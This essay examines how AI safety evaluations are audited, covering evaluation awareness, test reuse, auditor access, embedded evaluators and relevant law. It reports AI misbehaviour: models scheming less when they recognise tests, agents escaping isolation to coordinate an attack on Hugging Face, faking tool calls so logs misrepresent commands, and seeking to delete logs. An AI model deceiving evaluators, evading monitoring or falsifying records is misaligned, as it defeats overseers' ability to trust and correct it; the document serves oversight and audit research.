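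The audit has five steps:

1. Quote the safety claim word for word and put it in measurable form: the behaviour, how to score it, the model version, the intended setting and any threshold.
2. Build the two sets of conditions, and have people who don't know which is which try to tell them apart. List the cues that differ, such as benchmark-style formatting. If nobody can construct a defensible version of ordinary use, the ED stays unknown.
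3. Collect the available evidence of recognition, including what the model writes and, with the developer's help, what its internal state shows.
4. Run the same tasks on the same model version under ordinary-looking conditions and calculate the ED with its uncertainty. Then remove the suspicious cues one at a time to see which of them matter.
5. Rewrite the claim so that it goes no further than the evidence.

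How much of the claim survives depends on its form.

| Class | Typical claim | What remains after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The model can do X | The claim, for the conditions of the test |
| ED-degraded | The model does X in 5% of cases | A range or a one-sided limit |
| ED-inverted | In use, the model does X in at most 10% of cases | The result in the test only, because the claim about use is false |
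| ED-undetermined | Any claim whose ED nobody can estimate | A weaker claim, with a note of the missing evidence |

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of inversion. A model schemes in 5% of test cases and the safety limit is 10%, so it appears to pass. If the ED is −20 percentage points, because the model schemes less when a situation looks like a test, the rate in use is 5% − (−20%) = 25%, which is above the limit. A claim that a rate stays below a limit τ fails if the ED is less than P_T − τ, where P_T is the rate in the test. In the hacking test, the model's success rate was 27.8% and the threshold was 30%, so the claim would fail if the success rate in ordinary use were more than 2.2 percentage points higher than in the test.

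They then apply the method to the published results on anti-scheming training. The original claim would be that training brings the rate of scheming in use below some limit. The trained model schemed rarely under standard test conditions. But if ordinary use lacks the cues that prompt the model to reason about being tested, and so resembles the condition in which the researchers suppressed that reasoning, the true rate is closer to the higher figure from that condition. The public report gives no limit that an auditor could compare with that figure, and nobody had repeated the tasks under ordinary-looking conditions, so the result is a risk of inversion and not a proven case. The restricted claim is that training reduced covert actions under the reported conditions, that the reduction depended at least partly on awareness of the test, and that the result alone can't establish a lasting reduction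 in use.

The restricted claim is more useful than a general warning about evaluation awareness because it identifies an experiment that could settle the question. TRACE also requires a record of excluded cases, software settings and the date of access, so its report would be a good provenance document. But the paper applies the method only to incidents that others had already published, and reports no new measurements. The replay in step 4 is also still a test, so a model that is good enough at spotting tests would recognise both versions and behave well in both. The auditor would then measure an ED near zero and pass the claim as stable. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a model may notice cues that people miss. Real user conversations would be a better comparison where the company has permission to use them, though few involve the rare and dangerous situations that matter most.

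### When reuse is sound

A rule that every test must serve only one purpose would be wasteful, and sometimes dangerous. Good tasks take a lot of work to create. The developer of the mental health benchmark had to organise repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling because even clinicians struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Comparing a new model with an old one also requires testing both on the same tasks. And when a test exposes a dangerous fault, the company ought to use the transcripts to fix it, even though this makes the test less useful for measuring the next model.

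Reuse also helps teams understand their tests. According to Lambert, the main benefit of companies' work on their internal evaluations is being able to tell real differences between training runs from noise. For the open model Olmo 3, scores on most tests had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the set-up stayed the same. Teams learn a test's usual variation by running it many times, so they have to guess at it when the test is new.

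Keeping some tasks and the grading out of reach can avoid much of the harm from reuse. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that rewrites parts of its own software to improve its scores, which is hillclimbing without a person involved. The system never gives the agent access to the private tasks or the scoring program, and it grades solutions in a separate sandbox without relying on the agent's report of what it ran. It also holds suspiciously large improvements for review. These barriers stop the agent from reading or editing its hidden grade, but luck can still accumulate if the system keeps choosing the version with the best hidden score. A final claim therefore still needs tasks that played no part in the choice.

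A task can therefore move from the held-out set to the working set, but never back. The same applies to graders. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives the example of MedRSI, whose developers checked a medical judge against answers people had already settled and then froze it. If they had kept adjusting the judge while improving the system, a rising score could have come from changes to either one.

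Evaluation data should also be reused only for claims it can support. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported findings don't automatically support a third. A benchmark may show that a model answers legal questions well, and a law firm may show that its lawyers produce good memos with an AI tool. Neither result shows that the benchmark predicts memo quality. Anyone combining the results has to check that both studies concern the same system, kind of cases, conditions, outcome and period, or supply evidence that bridges any differences. Reynolds also warns that findings which look independent may share data or come from related models, as when one Claude researches a task and another rates it.

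If a result from the hacking test helped to choose a checkpoint in March, and the monitoring team then added rules based on the same transcripts, the developer can't simply reuse that result in June as evidence that the finished product is safe. It could run the product with its monitor on new tasks and base the claim on those results. If it has no new tasks, it can still publish the old score with the usage log and state that the company had already worked with the tasks.

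## Who may see the records

A usage log can show that the training team had already worked with the tasks behind a published score, but only people the company allows can read it. The company also controls access to the transcripts, the list of excluded runs and the cluster's job records in the invented hacking test. Auditors want the raw records because a summary leaves out whatever its author considered unimportant, such as the crashed runs that an engineer repeated over a weekend.

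Developers have reasons to refuse access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious users and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add the privacy of people whose data the company holds. They also point out that outsiders can use even ordinary online access to infer features of a model's design, extract training data or train an imitation. Each additional reader of a task set also raises the risk that it will leak and cause contamination.

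These objections apply to different records, so a company that has a good reason to withhold one may have no reason to withhold another.

| Record from the hacking test | Main objection to sharing it | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster's job records | They reveal how much computing power the company has | The auditor sees only jobs that used one checkpoint |
| Transcripts of the 200 runs | They contain working attacks, and reasoning that a rival could train on | The auditor reads them on the company's premises |
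| The 50 tasks and their answers | They may leak into training data | The auditor sees a random sample |
| Real user conversations, for comparison | Privacy | The auditor sees only those that users agreed to share |
| Minutes of the safety committee | Embarrassment or lawsuits | The auditor may publish the figure, the threshold and the decision |

Embarrassment is the weakest objection to sharing the records, because an audit is of little use if it can't reveal anything embarrassing. Transcripts are the hardest case because they contain the model's reasoning, which is both the best evidence that it exploited the grader and what a competitor would most like to have. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers said this overlap between intellectual property and evidence of risk was a source of arguments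 and redactions.

### When the developer keeps no transcripts

Outside testers worry about leaks too, because the developer receives every question they send. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some business customers "zero data retention", which means the company doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them, with some exceptions. Testers who have this arrangement can be more confident that their tasks won't end up in training data.

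However, the tester then has the only copy of the transcripts. Suppose an outside laboratory runs the 50 hacking tasks under this arrangement and the developer quotes the score in its safety report. An auditor at the developer may find billing records that show how many requests the laboratory sent, but no transcripts to check the score against. Nobody can verify the score if the laboratory has deleted its files, and even if it has kept them, there is no second copy to compare them with to see whether someone has altered a transcript.

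The laboratory could reduce the problem by giving the developer a cryptographic commitment to each transcript on the day of the test. An auditor who later gets the transcripts could check that they haven't changed. The developer could also keep a record of the number of requests, their dates and the model configuration used. Those records would be enough to reconcile the totals, but not to regrade individual runs.

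### Levels of assurance and levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
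| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor may have no financial tie to the company and still depend on it for nearly every fact. At higher levels the auditor can check more of those facts, but the work takes longer and costs more, and the company usually pays. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for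 audits.

A different scale describes what the evaluator receives. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to work. They combine the first two into three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access, in which evaluators can only send questions and read answers, with minimal information.
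- AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible words, and substantial information.
- AL3 gives full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information.

The developer's own evaluation results count as information, so evaluators with a higher access level see more of them. The time evaluators get with a model also varies, from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

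I think combining model access with information is a mistake for tracing, though it makes sense when the purpose is to find dangerous capabilities. An auditor who wants to know what happened to the 20 crashed runs needs comprehensive information but hardly any access to the model, since the weights contain no record of how many times somebody ran a test. A developer could safely refuse to share the weights and still open every log from the evaluation.

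Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can probably address most security concerns, such as accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms for documents, and audit trails that record which files a visitor opened. Evaluators' independence is still at risk because the developer usually decides who gets which level of access, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may get less next time. The company can also use an audit trail to see which line of enquiry the auditor is following, so someone outside the team under audit should hold the trail.

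### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented example of outsiders reading a developer's raw evaluation records followed an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test at OpenAI, agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the investigators could and couldn't examine.

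The three were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from the non-profit Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

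1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did different instances of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to the behaviour?

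OpenAI asked for the seventh question and set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR had earlier argued for a much wider inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that inquiry would include searching for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and could take weeks or months.

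#### What the investigators saw

The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. The message board copy had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request more data but could not take it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

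For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. An auditor with that sample can learn what the intruders did, but not how many other agents were involved. After the investigators noted in a draft report that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying them, but the planned two-day investigation would have covered less than a quarter of the final set.

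The investigators tested whether the new set was complete by tracing, with the board as the separate record. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the set covered a bit over 90% of that activity because many transcripts lacked small pieces. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably not much. The test is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't withheld a large group of transcripts, although the board data came from OpenAI too.

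The investigators couldn't query the main model, an internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and its own researchers couldn't use it either. The transcripts could show what the model had done and the reasons it had written down, but nobody could change one instruction and see whether the model would still have joined the attack.

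In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked tool calls, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because these entries were already false when they were logged. Many agents also wanted to edit or delete their logs afterwards. The investigators found no successful attempt but couldn't rule one out.

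Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5% or so of the agents. Sol missed a large amount of data in an early draft of one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another company might have been a better choice, though sending it OpenAI's transcripts would have raised a new confidentiality problem.

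#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed that METR could publish the broad scope and terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

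That statement is useful because readers can't judge a redaction without seeing what was removed. But METR concedes in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that these concerns affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them, but the footnote shows that an evaluator who takes no money can still depend on companies' goodwill.

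A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's version on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. The criticism is fair about the scope but less fair about the records, since OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts that no known law required it to share.

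### Trading model access for data and computing power

METR's investigators had a great deal of data and computing power but no access to the main model. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments on how far an auditor can make up for a lack of one resource with more of another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals the probe could see, how much data it got from the model, and its size, which stood in for computing power.

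The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, in 1,650 small classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into two classes. For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, which the auditor can see without looking inside the model.

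In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A probe given only the final predictions stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. A probe with full access to the internals scored roughly 0.7 on average, since faking several layers of internal signals is harder than swapping one answer.

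The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

| What the probe received | Score on familiar lies |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

One layer was therefore worth slightly more than thirty times as much data, and further layers added almost nothing. On one model, Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. More data sometimes lowered the scores on new kinds. An auditor would rarely know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

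Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify all three resources together. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead, at least for an audit like the first task. But two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used benchmark data. The experiments didn't test access to logs or documentation, which Goyal and colleagues mention only as possible extensions.

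I doubt the trade would work for provenance. If the developer of the hacking test withholds its job records, an auditor could run the model another 10,000 times and estimate its success rate very accurately, but would still not know that an engineer repeated 20 runs one weekend in spring.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first case at a leading AI developer, and the Hugging Face investigation as the second. At Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers have had on-site examiners for much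 longer.

Embedding an evaluator helps with evaluation data because the evaluator is present when people make decisions about it. An embedded evaluator could have seen the hacking team read only the successes, and asked about the failures before anyone calculated the score. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators should get whatever they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings it merely dislikes, and the evaluator would tell readers whether a redaction matters to the conclusions.

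Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised similar access. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the first partnership. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

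The choice of Accenture raises an obvious independence problem. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic (2025) had also already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. On the day of the new partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence, including that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture seems unable to meet that condition.

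Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. The organisation says that AI companies and their executives give it no money, and it planned to pay for its own work at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six people, with company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

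The terms had been in dispute only days before. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly supported editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators are free to disclose major redactions.

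A right of approval gives a company much more power than a right to redact, because the company can block the whole report and the public may never learn that it existed. Redaction at least leaves a gap that the evaluator can point to. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Unless such a contract defines "confidential" narrowly, it could have much the same effect as a veto.

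Employee-like access also has limited value if employees are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who have read the story may hesitate to mention an awkward test result to an outside evaluator. Companies could address this by stating in writing which evaluators their employees may speak to and what they may show them.

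### What the law requires

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that the steps are voluntary and that the document signalled no government regulation for now. A company that ignores the pledge therefore breaks no law. Legal duties come from other sources, and some cover records while others cover publication or audits.

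| Text | Main duty regarding evaluation evidence | Who can look further |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| EU code of practice | Document evaluations and report on them to the AI Office | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | State authorities receive some reports |
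| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | State authorities receive the reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Publish a safety framework that covers the use of third parties | An independent auditor, every year |

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep evaluation results. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce the rules for these models from August 2026. The Act's better-known duty to keep automatic logs applies to high-risk systems in use, such as software that screens job applicants, not to a developer's test runs. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

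The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to keep each version of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release. They also promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues offer their own interpretation, matching their three access levels to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative".

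California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to hire any. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator three years later should therefore still find what the company removed from the report, though not necessarily the transcripts behind it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues write that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation and didn't have to be reported under this law.

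The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. As of December 2026, the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois' SB 315 goes furthest on audits. It requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its section on safety frameworks, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. The audit's usefulness for tracing may depend on what the developer has promised in its framework. The auditor can ask for the list of the 20 crashed runs if the developer has committed to keeping every run and explaining each exclusion, but has much less to check the company's records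 against if the developer has promised only "rigorous evaluations".
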